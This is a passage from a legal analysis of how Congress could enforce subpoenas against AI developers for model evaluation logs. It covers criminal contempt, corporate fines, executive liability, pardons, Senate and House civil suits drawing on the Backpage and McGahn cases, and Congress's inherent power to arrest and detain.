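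Lerner's case is the closest of the nine to that of a private witness. She had overseen tax-exempt groups at the Internal Revenue Service, and Republicans suspected her of mistreating conservative ones. At a hearing she declared her innocence and then invoked her Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The House decided that her opening statement had waived the right, but the US attorney disagreed and did not present the case to a grand jury. An AI engineer who properly invoked the right could hope for the same decision, but a company that withheld logs could not, because companies don't have that right.

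That leaves de la Torre and Black, and Black's referral is less than three months old. Two cases are too few to estimate a prosecution rate, but they show that a unanimous vote does not guarantee a quick prosecution, even when no president's secrets are involved.

Private people have also faced section 192 charges without a vote of the full House. In 2009 the baseball player Miguel Tejada pleaded guilty under that section to misleading House committee staff about another player's drug use and received a year's probation. His case involved a plea agreement and a false account rather than a withheld document, so it would be a poor model for prosecuting an AI developer that openly refused a subpoena.

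### What a company could pay

Prosecutors could probably charge a company under section 192, although they do not seem to have done so in any reported case. The section applies to "every person," and federal law generally treats a corporation as a person unless the context indicates otherwise. A company would object that section 192 requires jail as well as a fine, which suggests that Congress meant only human beings.

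The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Union Supply Co.* (1909). Prosecutors had charged a margarine company under a law that punished violators with both a fine and imprisonment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a law sets two penalties and one is impossible, a court should impose the other. A court could therefore fine an AI developer even though it can't jail a company. To make the charge easier to prove, the committee should address its subpoena to the company as well as to an executive.

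The maximum fine comes from section 3571 of the federal criminal code. Contempt of Congress carries up to a year in jail, which makes it a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious kind. The usual maximum fine for a Class A misdemeanor is $200,000 for an organization and $100,000 for an individual. The older $1,000 limit in section 192 does not lower these maximums, because section 192 does not exempt the offense from section 3571.

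OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so it would have taken in enough to cover the $200,000 maximum fine in about eight minutes. Alphabet, with revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, would have needed about 18 seconds. If prosecutors charged a company with two counts, one for withholding documents and one for refusing to send a witness, the maximum would double. They probably couldn't charge each of 10,000 withheld logs as a separate offense, because courts have refused to let prosecutors multiply contempts by repeating essentially the same demand.

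Section 3571 also allows a fine of twice the gain anyone made from the offense, or twice the loss it caused someone else, which in theory could reach billions of dollars. If a developer hid a safety review until after it had sold shares, and investors overpaid as a result, prosecutors would have to show how much of the price came from withholding the review from Congress, since investors might have bought the shares anyway. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that a jury must decide facts that raise a company's maximum fine, and section 3571 does not allow this larger fine if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. For most refusals, $200,000 is the more realistic limit.

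A judge could also put a convicted company on probation for up to five years, and prosecutors might ask the judge to make producing the withheld records a condition. Unlike a fine, that condition could get Congress the records. No court seems to have considered such a condition in a contempt of Congress case, and the company could argue that it would use a punishment to enforce the subpoena.

A fine would therefore do little to deter a large developer with a damaging document to hide. Its lawyers would probably charge more than $200,000 to defend the case. A conviction could still hurt its reputation and its dealings with regulators, but the harm would depend on how much customers and officials cared.

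### An executive's risk of jail

The threat is much greater for an executive, who would have to serve any jail sentence herself. The risk is obvious if a committee addresses its subpoena to the chief executive, but an executive might also be liable if the subpoena names only the company. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), which involved a grand jury subpoena, the Supreme Court held that an order to a corporation is in effect an order to the people responsible for running it. If they know about the order and prevent the company from obeying it, they are guilty too.

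By that reasoning, Altman could be liable if he told employees not to send the GPT-5.6 Sol logs, and so could a senior lawyer who had the authority to release the logs but blocked their release. An engineer who had access to the logs but no authority to release them would be much harder to convict. Prosecutors would look for emails or meeting notes showing who decided to withhold the logs.

Section 192 requires at least a month in jail, and the judge in Bannon's case treated that minimum as mandatory. Courts have not always imposed it. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, received probation and a fine after pleading guilty in 1988 to four charges of withholding information from Congress during the Iran-Contra affair. But Bannon and Navarro each served four months, and prosecutors would probably cite their sentences in a case against an AI executive who ignored the subpoena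 completely.

The executive would also have to consider how long a prosecution takes. Navarro's case took about 17 months from the House vote to the verdict, and an executive in that position would have to run the company while facing a criminal charge. If OpenAI paid her legal bills, shareholders could ask why it had chosen to fight. These pressures give an executive reason to settle even if she expects to win.

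### Pardons

A president can pardon contempt of Congress like any other federal crime, even before prosecutors bring charges, but not before the offense occurs. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned McFarlane and two other officials who had pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress over Iran-Contra. A pardon can also cover a company. In March 2025 Trump pardoned HDR Global Trading, the operator of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, which had admitted violating a law against money laundering.

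A pardon would remove the punishment for contempt but not the duty to comply with a subpoena. If Trump pardoned an OpenAI executive for withholding logs in 2027, a committee could issue a new subpoena, and refusing it would be a new offense. Trump could pardon that offense too while in office. He could also pardon past refusals shortly before he leaves in January 2029, so that the executive could not be prosecuted for them under the next president.

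A pardon for some other crime can make it harder to refuse to testify, because someone who no longer faces prosecution may lose Fifth Amendment protection. Senator Rand Paul argued on this basis that Anthony Fauci, who had declined to answer his committee's questions, had no right to remain silent about the pandemic. Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026) reports that Joe Biden had pardoned Fauci for any federal offenses committed between 1 January 2014 and 19 January 2025. But the pardon did not cover what Fauci might say at the hearing in July 2026. Republicans had said that false statements there could expose him to perjury charges, according to Greene's *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress* (2026).

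The possibility of new perjury charges is a weak reason to stay silent, since anyone can avoid perjury by testifying truthfully. Fauci would have a stronger claim if an answer could expose him to a state prosecution or to a charge that his pardon did not cover. An AI executive offered a broad pardon for events such as the 2026 break-ins could face the same problem. The pardon could protect her from prosecution but leave her with fewer grounds for refusing to tell Congress what happened. She could probably turn it down, because in 1915 the Supreme Court allowed a newspaper editor, George Burdick, to refuse a pardon that President Woodrow Wilson had offered in order to make him testify.

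### Friends and opponents of the administration

A House committee led by Democrats would have to send any referral in 2027 or 2028 to prosecutors who answer to Trump. The US attorney in Washington would make the first decision. Jeanine Pirro held that post when Paul sought Fauci's prosecution, and The New York Sun's *Fauci Contempt Referral Easier Said Than Done* (2026) explained that she could make the charging decision herself or leave it to a grand jury.

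If the administration favored the developer, prosecutors could leave the referral unanswered. They would not have to declare the subpoena invalid, and their inaction would be hard to distinguish from ordinary delay. De la Torre's referral has gone unanswered for two years, though he has no obvious political protection. The House could complain and hold hearings, but it probably could not force the Justice Department to act.

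A developer in conflict with the administration would face more danger. Anthropic, for example, has fought with the Defense Department over how the military may use its models. Trump's Justice Department has pursued several of his opponents, including former FBI director James Comey and New York attorney general Letitia James. *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department* (Brandenburg, 2026) lists these cases among those that grand juries and courts have thrown out. Brandenburg is not a neutral observer, since he used to work for the department and now runs an institute at Fauci's university. Still, the failed cases show that the administration's hostility is not enough to secure a conviction.

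The Fauci case also shows that the department may hesitate to prosecute a political opponent. A Senate committee voted along party lines on 6 August 2026 to hold Fauci in contempt, and Paul tried to send the case to Vice President JD Vance for certification without a full Senate vote. Administration officials doubted that this was "procedurally sound," and Trump had not decided whether he wanted a prosecution, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026). Stanley Brand, who represented Bannon and Navarro, told the *Journal* that such a referral was "null and void." A Democratic House could avoid this defect by holding a floor vote.

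To convict an Anthropic executive on a Democratic committee's referral, the department would also have to defend the committee's subpoena as a proper use of legislative power. But in November 2026 it sent leading Democrats letters raising the possibility of criminal charges over aggressive oversight of Trump and his aides. The letters questioned whether such inquiries had a "legitimate legislative purpose," according to News From The States' *Democrats plan investigations of Trump* (2026). Reason's *Trump's legal rationales for prosecuting congressional investigators range from vague to implausible* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered an investigation of Democratic legislators for "threatening a lot of people." The department could argue that AI safety is a different subject from Trump's conduct, but it might not want to strengthen the committee's legal position.

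If the Justice Department charged Anthropic but ignored a similar refusal by OpenAI, Anthropic could claim selective prosecution. It would have to show that prosecutors had spared a company in much the same position and had acted for an improper reason, such as punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Defendants rarely win with this argument. Anthropic would have a better chance if the House had referred both companies for prosecution on the same day over the same kind of records, because a judge could then compare the two cases directly.

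A Democratic referral of an AI developer will therefore probably not lead to a trial before January 2029, especially if the developer is on good terms with Trump. An executive who refuses to comply would still risk prosecution under the next administration unless Trump pardons her before he leaves. That risk gives the committee some leverage, but it won't secure the logs by any particular date.

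## Court orders to comply

A chamber that doesn't want to depend on the Justice Department can sue instead, and a subpoena recipient who disobeys the judge's order can face daily fines. In 2016 the Senate used such a suit to get about 110,000 pages from Backpage, a classified advertising website whose chief executive had refused to search its files. A statute authorizes the Senate's suits, but the courts have not settled whether the House, which has no such statute, can sue without one. A Senate suit over an AI developer's evaluation logs would probably produce most of them within about a year of the subpoena, but a House suit could still be on appeal when that House's term ends.

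### How the Senate sues

Section 1365 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1978, lets the federal district court in Washington hear suits by the Senate or its committees to enforce their subpoenas. Before the Senate's lawyers can sue, a majority of the committee must approve a resolution and send it to the full Senate with a written report. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement of Senate subpena or order* requires the report to explain how the committee issued the subpoena, how far the recipient has complied and what objections the recipient raised. The report must also compare the likely effect of a lawsuit with that of a criminal referral and of a contempt trial by the Senate itself.

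The full Senate then votes on whether to direct its lawyers to sue. Opponents can filibuster, as they can with a contempt resolution, according to *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, a guide from Co-Equal, a nonprofit that advises Congress on oversight. Two days after the November election, Morrison Foerster reported that Democrats were on track to hold at least 54 Senate seats. They might therefore need up to six Republican votes to reach the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

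Section 1365 does not clearly cover a subpoena addressed to a private company. It covers subpoenas to "any natural person", meaning a human being, and to bodies acting under state authority. A later sentence requires the court to issue an order to any "entity or person" that refuses, but a company could argue that this sentence describes the order and does not widen the court's jurisdiction. A Senate committee that wanted the GPT-5.6 Sol logs would avoid this argument by addressing its subpoena to Sam Altman or another executive who controls them.

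Section 1365 largely excludes federal officials. While Congress was drafting it, Antonin Scalia, then a Justice Department lawyer, testified that courts should stay out of disputes between Congress and the executive branch over information. Congress then exempted officials who refuse in their official capacity by asserting a governmental privilege that the executive branch has authorized. The Senate can still sue an official who refuses for a personal reason, such as the Fifth Amendment. If the administration told a federal scientist to withhold her test results for GPT-5.6 Sol as privileged, the Senate probably could not sue her under this section. OpenAI's executives could not use the exemption, because they are not federal officers or employees.

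The Congressional Research Service counted at least six suits that the Senate had authorized under section 1365, none of them against an executive branch official. In such a suit, the judge decides only whether to enforce the part of the subpoena that the Senate has brought to court. The judge can refuse to enforce an invalid subpoena but cannot modify it or set it aside. The suit can continue after a Congress ends if the committee or the Senate certifies to the court that it still wants the records.

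### The Backpage case

Backpage was the second-largest classified advertising website in the United States. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that traffickers were using the site's adult section to sell children for sex, and wanted to know how the company screened its ads. The company's general counsel gave an interview in June 2015 but left several important questions unanswered, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*.

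On 7 July the subcommittee subpoenaed 41 categories of documents from Backpage. The company objected that the demand was too broad and violated the First Amendment. In August it asked the subcommittee to take the dispute to court, where Backpage could raise its objections without first risking a conviction.

The subcommittee withdrew that subpoena on 1 October and sent a narrower one, covering eight categories of documents, to Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer. Addressing it to a person also brought it clearly within section 1365. The lawsuit concerned three of the requests, which sought documents on how employees and software reviewed, edited or deleted adult ads, on banned terms and other limits on posting, and on how the company verified or blocked accounts. A committee investigating an AI developer's safeguards would ask for similar records, such as the rules for handling security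 alerts and the messages in which employees applied them.

Ferrer argued that the subpoena exceeded the subcommittee's authority, asked for irrelevant material and intruded on Backpage's editorial decisions. The subcommittee had told him to list any privileged documents in a privilege log by 23 October, but he never supplied one. The subcommittee overruled his objections on 3 November. Ten days later Backpage sent more than 16,800 pages, of which about 16,300 were its responses to law enforcement subpoenas. It produced only 65 pages on the three central requests, and 21 of those were already public. Its lawyers said that even a complete search of its files would be unconstitutional.

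The Senate voted 96–0 to sue, and the subcommittee filed its case on 29 March 2016. Ferrer argued that the Senate could not ask a court to enforce only three of the eight requests, since that would modify the subpoena. Judge Rosemary Collyer disagreed, because the statute bars the court from modifying a subpoena but does not bar the Senate from suing to enforce part of it.

On 5 August Collyer ordered Ferrer to produce the documents within ten days. She found no support for the claim that searching a company's files restricts its speech. Ferrer had not identified any documents whose disclosure would harm protected expression, and she thought any effect on speech was slight compared with the Senate's need to understand online trafficking. *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinion Upholding Subpoena* (Bean, 2020) also quotes her finding that Ferrer had refused to discuss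 narrowing the requests to reduce the burden. When Backpage said it would have to review hundreds of employees' emails to reconstruct how it screened ads, Collyer wrote, "So be it." An AI developer that had kept no orderly record of who saw a security alert could expect a similar answer.

Ferrer appealed and asked three courts to suspend the order in the meantime. Collyer refused. The D.C. Circuit briefly paused the order, as Just Security's *Judicial Enforcement of a Senate Subpoena of Backpage.com* reported, but then refused a longer suspension. The Supreme Court denied his request on 13 September. That day he produced about 110,000 pages and, for the first time in court, claimed attorney-client privilege and work product protection for some of the rest.

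Collyer ruled three days later that Ferrer had lost those protections by failing to provide a log on time. She explained in later orders, excerpted in *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinions on Backpage Requests* (Bean, 2020), that the Senate expected to consider every objection before it sued, so a subpoena recipient who saved some objections for the judge would deprive the subcommittee of its chance to rule on them. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless let Ferrer keep the disputed documents during his appeal. He delivered the others in late November, and the subcommittee published some of them with its final report in January 2017.

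| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2015 | Subcommittee first contacts Backpage | – |
| 7 July 2015 | First subpoena, to the company | 83 |
| 1 October 2015 | Narrower subpoena, to Ferrer | 86 |
| 3 November 2015 | Subcommittee overrules his objections | 33 |
| 17 March 2016 | Senate votes to sue | 135 |
| 29 March 2016 | Subcommittee files suit | 12 |
| 5 August 2016 | Judge orders production | 129 |
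| 13 September 2016 | Supreme Court refuses to suspend the order; Ferrer produces about 110,000 pages | 39 |
| 10 January 2017 | Subcommittee issues its final report | 119 |
| 16 May 2017 | Appeals court dismisses the case | 126 |

The Senate waited 434 days from the first subpoena to the large production in September 2016. The lawsuit took 168 of those days, and negotiation, rulings on objections and Senate procedure took the other 266. A committee that wanted to move faster could therefore save the most time before going to court.

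### What survives of the Backpage rulings

In *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* (2017), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot without deciding whether Collyer was right. By then, the subcommittee had finished its investigation and no longer wanted the documents Ferrer had withheld. Ferrer argued that the court could still help him by ordering the Senate to return or destroy the ones he had produced. Judge David Tatel wrote that the separation of powers, including the Speech or Debate Clause, barred such an order.

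It also vacated Collyer's rulings, canceling their legal effect. Courts usually do this when the winning side's own actions end a case before the appeal, because the loser would otherwise be bound by a decision that no higher court could review. The subcommittee did not object. Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege, Congressional Investigations* (2017) concluded that the decision "wipes the slate clean" on whether Congress can compel privileged documents.

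A judge in a suit over AI records could find Collyer's reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it, including her ruling that a late privilege log forfeits the privilege. A developer would be unwise to count on a judge rejecting that ruling, since it can easily avoid the risk by listing its privilege claims before the committee's deadline.

Tatel's opinion is still binding in Washington. If OpenAI handed over its logs under a court order, it could not expect to get them back by winning on appeal, and it could not stop the committee from publishing them as part of legitimate legislative work. Tatel left open whether a court could block a disclosure that had nothing to do with legislation or that arguably broke the law.

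To preserve an appeal, the recipient has to disobey the judge's order, accept a finding of contempt of court and appeal that finding. William Cammisano, who had refused to comply with a subpoena from the same Senate subcommittee, did this, and in 1981 the D.C. Circuit considered his objections but rejected them. An AI executive who believed the judge was wrong about trade secrets would therefore have to choose between producing the logs, which could not be undone, and risking jail or mounting fines to preserve the appeal.

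### Whether the House can sue

The House authorizes a lawsuit by passing a resolution or through its Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, made up of the Speaker and other leaders of both parties. The majority party controls both routes. The authorization should expressly mention lawsuits. In *Reed v. County Commissioners* (1928), the Supreme Court threw out a Senate committee's suit for ballot boxes from a disputed election because the Senate had given the committee broad powers to investigate but had not clearly authorized it to sue.

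Co-Equal lists five suits that the House brought between 2008 and 2019 to enforce subpoenas, all against current or former executive branch officials. The House has no comparable recent experience suing a private company.

The suit against Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, came closest to settling whether the House has the right to sue. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed him to testify about whether President Trump had obstructed an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Justice Department advised McGahn that he did not have to testify, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court declines to enforce subpoena of former White House counsel* (2020). The committee sued in August. On 25 November, in *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2019), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered him to appear. McGahn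 then had the order suspended while he appealed.

A plaintiff needs both standing, which means a concrete injury that a court can remedy, and a cause of action, which is a legal right to bring that kind of claim. On appeal, a three-judge panel dismissed the case for lack of standing. The full D.C. Circuit reversed by seven votes to two in August 2020. Three weeks later the panel dismissed the suit again because the House had no cause of action.

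Judge Thomas Griffith wrote for the D.C. Circuit panel in *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2020) that judges should not give the House a right to sue that Congress had left out. In 1978, Congress had expressly allowed the Senate to sue but had not included the House. The House also relied on the Declaratory Judgment Act, which lets federal courts declare the rights of parties to a dispute. Griffith replied that the Act provides a remedy only to those who already have a right that a court can enforce. He added that Congress could pass a statute allowing the House to sue.

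Judge Judith Rogers dissented. The Supreme Court had said in *McGrain v. Daugherty* that Congress's power of inquiry includes "process to enforce it," and she read this to include a lawsuit. She also thought the right to compel testimony was itself the enforceable right that the Declaratory Judgment Act requires. The House also argues that the 1978 law gave the Senate an extra option without taking anything away from the House.

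The full court agreed to hear the case a second time, but it never ruled. In May 2021, with Joe Biden in office, McGahn agreed to testify behind closed doors, as Law360's *Committee on the Judiciary v. Donald McGahn, II* reported. Two months later, in *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2021), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case and vacated Griffith's opinion, but it left in place the full court's earlier decision that the committee had standing.

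A House committee that sued OpenAI could therefore show an injury, but would still have to persuade the court that it had a cause of action. Trial judges accepted House suits in 2008 and 2013, and Armstrong and colleagues write that lawyers largely understand the House to have authority similar to the Senate's. Griffith's main point, that Congress gave this right to sue only to the Senate, would apply equally to a suit against OpenAI, though his concern about conflicts between Congress and the executive branch would not. The House would probably win before a trial judge, but OpenAI would have a serious argument on appeal. Congress could remove the doubt by passing the statute Griffith suggested, though Trump could veto it.

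### Fines that grow every day

If a recipient disobeys the court's order, the committee goes back to the judge, who requires the recipient to explain why the court should not find contempt. Under section 1365, the judge decides the matter in a short proceeding without a jury. The statute sets no maximum penalty, but any penalty must be meant to compel obedience, so the judge can jail an executive until she produces the records or impose a fine that grows until she does.

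In 2023, the D.C. Circuit upheld a $350,000 fine against Twitter. A judge had ordered the company to give a special counsel data from Trump's account under a search warrant, and it had missed the deadline. She set a fine of $50,000 for the first day of further delay, doubling each day after that, and Twitter finished complying three days late. That case concerned a criminal investigation, but a judge enforcing a congressional subpoena would have a similar power to coerce.

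If a judge ordered OpenAI to produce the GPT-5.6 Sol logs and set a flat fine of $100,000 a day for refusing, the total would pass the usual maximum criminal fine of $200,000 on the third day and reach $9 million after 90 days. Even that might be too little to pressure a company with OpenAI's revenue.

If the judge instead copied the fine in the Twitter case, the total would pass $50 million on the tenth day and $1.6 billion on the fifteenth. The judge would presumably cap the total before then. In 1947 the Supreme Court told judges setting a coercive fine to consider the defendant's resources and how well the fine is likely to work, so a judge could justify fining OpenAI far more than a small company.

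A coercive fine, unlike a criminal one, keeps growing until the company complies or the judge ends it. But a judge can't use it to force someone to do the impossible, such as producing logs that no longer exist.

If the Senate sued to enforce a subpoena to Altman, he would personally owe any fine. OpenAI could reimburse him, which would weaken the pressure to comply, but he would have to serve any jail time himself. Courts can also punish a company that knows about an order against its chief executive and helps him defy it.

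### What a judge can do that a committee cannot

A judge can make a ruling on a privilege claim that binds both sides, while a committee can only overrule the claim and threaten contempt. If OpenAI withheld parts of an internal safety review as legal advice, the judge could read the review privately and decide which passages were privileged. OpenAI might accept this more readily than an inspection by committee staff, because the committee would not see the withheld parts until the judge had ruled.

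The judge would need help with evaluation logs, since someone who has never seen the test environment may not understand the commands in them. Federal judges can appoint a special master, an outside lawyer or expert who examines the disputed material and reports back. A special master with technical knowledge could check, for example, whether OpenAI had blacked out a working cyberattack or only an embarrassing alert.

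A court can also make a party specify which documents it is withholding. The House Oversight Committee sued Attorney General Eric Holder in August 2012 for documents about a failed operation to trace smuggled guns. In 2014 the judge ordered the Justice Department to list the documents it was withholding, rather than rely on a general claim of privilege, and to produce any it could not justify withholding. The department delivered more than 64,000 pages that November, over two years after the committee sued.

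A judge may be less able to protect a company's secrets from Congress than from a private litigant. Section 1365 does not allow the court to modify a Senate subpoena, so OpenAI could not count on a protective order like the one it obtained in the copyright suits over its training data. The section does not cover House suits, but earlier D.C. Circuit decisions would still make a judge reluctant to tell a committee how to handle documents. OpenAI would do better to negotiate confidentiality terms before the judge ruled, while it still had something to offer in return.

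### How long a suit over evaluation logs would take

The Backpage timetable gives a reasonable estimate for the Senate. If a committee subpoenaed Altman for the GPT-5.6 Sol logs on 1 March 2027 and the case moved as fast as the one against Ferrer, OpenAI would produce most of them in mid-February 2028. The Senate can move faster. In November 1993 it voted to enforce a subpoena for the diaries of Senator Bob Packwood, whom its ethics committee was investigating for sexual misconduct. A judge ordered him to comply 83 days after the vote, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist refused to suspend the order 37 days after that. At that pace, and with two months for objections before the vote, Altman would have no way left to delay by about the end of August 2027.

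The logs might take longer to arrive than Packwood's diaries did, because engineers would have to find and export them. Documents covered by a genuine privilege dispute could take even longer, and Ferrer never produced the documents in his.

A House suit is much harder to predict. The trial judge in the McGahn case ruled less than four months after the committee sued, but McGahn did not agree to testify until 17 months after that. In the Holder case, the court took more than 13 months to decide that the lawsuit could proceed. Both disputes involved claims on behalf of a president. OpenAI could not make such claims, so a suit against the company should be simpler, but it would still begin with an argument about whether the House can sue.

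The outcome may depend on whether a court suspends the order during the appeal. Ferrer failed to get a general suspension and had to produce most of his documents within weeks, while his appeal was pending. McGahn got a suspension and did not testify until the parties settled. Judges deciding whether to suspend an order consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, and the open question about the House's cause of action would give OpenAI a better argument than Ferrer had. If the House sued in August 2027 and won an order that December, it could have the logs early in 2028 unless a court suspended the order. In that case, the appeal might continue past 3 January 2029, when the House's term and its subpoena would expire.

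Even a quick lawsuit would be too slow for some purposes. A committee that wanted the logs before Congress voted on an AI bill in the summer of 2027 would probably not get them in time. It also could not rely on a suit to learn whether a model in use had a dangerous flaw, because the company might replace the model before the judge ruled. Delay would matter less to an inquiry into why OpenAI kept testing after its security alerts in 2026, if the company preserved the records.

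A committee can also limit the damage by suing over only a few of its requests. In the Backpage case, the Senate went to court over three of its eight. A committee could ask a judge to order production of only the security alerts of 27 June and 5 July 2026 and the messages employees sent about them, and keep negotiating over the rest. The judge could read those documents in a few days.

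## Punishment by Congress itself

Each chamber can, without a prosecutor's help, arrest, try and jail a person who defies it. Neither has done this since the Senate jailed a lawyer and an airline executive in a case that ended in 1935. Some members of Congress now want to impose daily fines instead, but neither chamber seems ever to have fined an outsider for contempt. In 2024 the House rejected a fine on Attorney General Merrick Garland by 210 votes to 204. The House could probably detain an AI executive lawfully for withholding evaluation logs, but a court might release the executive on bail until the House's power to detain them expired. A fine on the company would be hard to collect.

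### From the warrant to release

Suppose that in 2027 Sam Altman refused to produce the GPT-5.6 Sol logs and the House decided to punish him itself. A simple majority would first pass a resolution ordering the Speaker to issue an arrest warrant. *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 2* records a signed and sealed warrant of this kind from 1795. The sergeant at arms or a deputy could then arrest Altman anywhere in the country, as the Senate's deputy did when he arrested Mally Daugherty in Cincinnati.

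The officers would bring Altman to the bar of the House, the place in the chamber where an outsider stands to face the members. By tradition the accused hears the charges, learns who made them, has a lawyer, and can summon witnesses. The members then vote on guilt and on the penalty.

The full House need not hear all the evidence itself. In 1865 A. P. Field assaulted a congressman, and a committee of five took the testimony while Field listened and questioned the witnesses. The House then ordered the Speaker to reprimand him. In 1993 the Supreme Court refused to interfere with the Senate's use of a committee to hear evidence in a judge's impeachment trial. The Congressional Research Service infers that a committee could do the same in a contempt case, though no court has ruled on that.

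The House could sentence Altman to a fixed term or hold him until he produced the logs. He could get out by complying, by persuading a judge that his detention was unlawful, or by waiting for the session to end. The House generally cannot hold anyone after the session ends, so if it detained Altman in February 2027, it would have to release him by 3 January 2028.

The end-of-session limit is less certain for the Senate, because it is a continuing body. In 1871 the Senate debated whether it could hold two uncooperative witnesses in custody after it adjourned, and decided to release them. The House once ignored the limit, in 1870, when it sentenced Patrick Wood to three months in jail for assaulting a member, a term that ran past adjournment. Wood did not challenge the sentence.

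### A bribe and a real estate pool

The limit comes from *Anderson v. Dunn*. In 1818 Colonel John Anderson offered Congressman Lewis Williams $500 for favors (Graber and Whittington, "Anderson v. Dunn," 2013). The House had Anderson arrested, heard eleven witnesses on his behalf and found him guilty. Speaker Henry Clay reprimanded him and let him go. Anderson then sued Thomas Dunn, the sergeant at arms, for assault and false imprisonment.

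The Supreme Court ruled for Dunn in 1821. It reasoned that without a power to punish contempt, the House would be exposed to "every indignity and interruption" that outsiders might plan. But the Court limited the House to "the least possible power adequate to the end proposed". It identified that power as imprisonment, which it said must end when the House adjourns.

Sixty years later the Court ruled against the House. The case began in 1876, when a House committee investigated a Washington real estate pool. Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had failed while owing money to the United States, had an interest in the pool. Hallet Kilbourn, the pool's manager, refused to hand over papers or answer certain questions, and the House jailed him in the District of Columbia for 45 days.

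In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881), the Supreme Court held that the House had no authority to jail Kilbourn because it was investigating private business that it could not legislate on and that a bankruptcy court was already handling. The committee's members were immune from his suit, but John Thompson, the sergeant at arms, was not, and Kilbourn later won damages.

OpenAI would cite *Kilbourn* in any dispute over its internal records. The argument would probably fail, since later decisions allow Congress to investigate any business it could regulate. The ruling against Thompson may matter more in practice, because a sergeant at arms who expects to be sued has reason to ask for careful legal advice before arresting a chief executive.

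### The lawyer and the torn letters

William MacCracken's case is the closest precedent for a dispute over company records. He had been the first federal regulator of aviation and later represented several airlines as a lawyer. In 1934 a Senate committee under Hugo Black of Alabama was investigating how the government had awarded airmail contracts. On 31 January it ordered MacCracken to bring all his papers on the subject immediately.

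MacCracken appeared that day but said many of the papers were privileged. At the committee's suggestion, he telegraphed his clients to ask whether they would waive the privilege. The next day he let Gilbert Givven, an employee of Western Air Express, go through that airline's files unsupervised and remove some papers. MacCracken's law partner gave similar permission to L. H. Brittin, a vice president of Northwest Airways. Brittin tore up the papers he took and threw them in a wastebasket. Investigators later searched sacks of trash and pasted most of the torn papers back together.

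The Senate ordered MacCracken, Brittin, Givven and Harris Hanshue, the president of Western Air Express, to explain why it should not punish them. MacCracken refused to appear, arguing that only courts could punish a completed act, so the Senate ordered his arrest.

MacCracken wanted the Senate to arrest him while it was out of session, so that a court could free him before his trial. According to *Wanted Dead or Alive*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration, he went to the apartment of the sergeant at arms, Chesley Jurney, on a Saturday night and insisted that he was under arrest. Jurney, an old friend, said that he had left the warrant at his office, but MacCracken stayed the night anyway. Jurney arrested him on Monday, and a judge upheld the arrest the same day.

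The Senate convicted MacCracken and Brittin, sentenced each to ten days in jail, and acquitted the other two. Brittin served his sentence immediately. MacCracken appealed and stayed free on a $5,000 bond.

In *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Senate without a dissent. Justice Louis Brandeis rejected MacCracken's argument that a chamber may only remove an obstruction, not punish one that has ended. Under that rule, a witness could escape punishment by burning subpoenaed papers, because nothing would remain to produce. Brandeis also held that the criminal statute of 1857 had not taken away the chambers' own power to punish.

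MacCracken also said that he had surrendered everything he had and was not responsible for what Brittin did. Brandeis replied that this was a question of guilt for the Senate to decide. A court reviewing the detention could ask only whether the Senate had jurisdiction, meaning the authority to try him for that kind of conduct. An AI executive who claimed that an engineer had deleted the logs without his knowledge would therefore have to convince the chamber's members, and a judge might refuse to hear the argument.

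The case is some evidence that arresting a witness gets documents produced. Jurney first took MacCracken into custody on 2 February, under an earlier warrant, and by 5 February the committee had all the papers left in his files. But MacCracken had started asking his clients for waivers before that warrant was issued, so he might have produced the papers without it.

### Why Congress stopped

According to the Congressional Research Service, the House and Senate began 14 of these proceedings between 1795 and 1857, and in eight of them they punished the person or got the testimony or documents. Members came to see the trials as slow and cumbersome.

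Congress gradually came to rely on the 1857 criminal statute instead, because it left the trial to a court and allowed sentences that outlasted the session. In 1934, the Senate twice postponed MacCracken's case to deal with other business, including an appropriations bill, and floor time has become scarcer since.

Congress also has no obvious place to hold a prisoner. The Capitol has no jail, and Jurney held MacCracken overnight at the Willard Hotel. MacCracken and Brittin both served their sentences in the District of Columbia jail, which the city government now runs. A chamber would need the city's cooperation or a secure building of its own.

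### The case for fines

With a fine, Congress would not have to arrest anyone or find a place to hold them. The legal argument for fines is that courts can impose them for contempt without a statute authorizing it, so if Congress has a similar inherent power, it should have a similar choice of penalties. It also seems odd to let Congress jail people but not fine them, since a fine is milder.

Supporters of fines can find some help in the old cases. In *Anderson* the Court said any punishment other than imprisonment would be "mere commutation for confinement", which may mean a chamber can accept money in place of jail time. In *Kilbourn* the Court mentioned punishment "by fine or imprisonment" but left open how far that power goes.

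Neither remark was a ruling on fines, because neither man had been fined. The sentence in *Anderson* can also be read as an argument against fines. If a fine is only a substitute for confinement, the House may have to be ready to jail a person who doesn't pay, and its claim to the money may lapse when the session ends.

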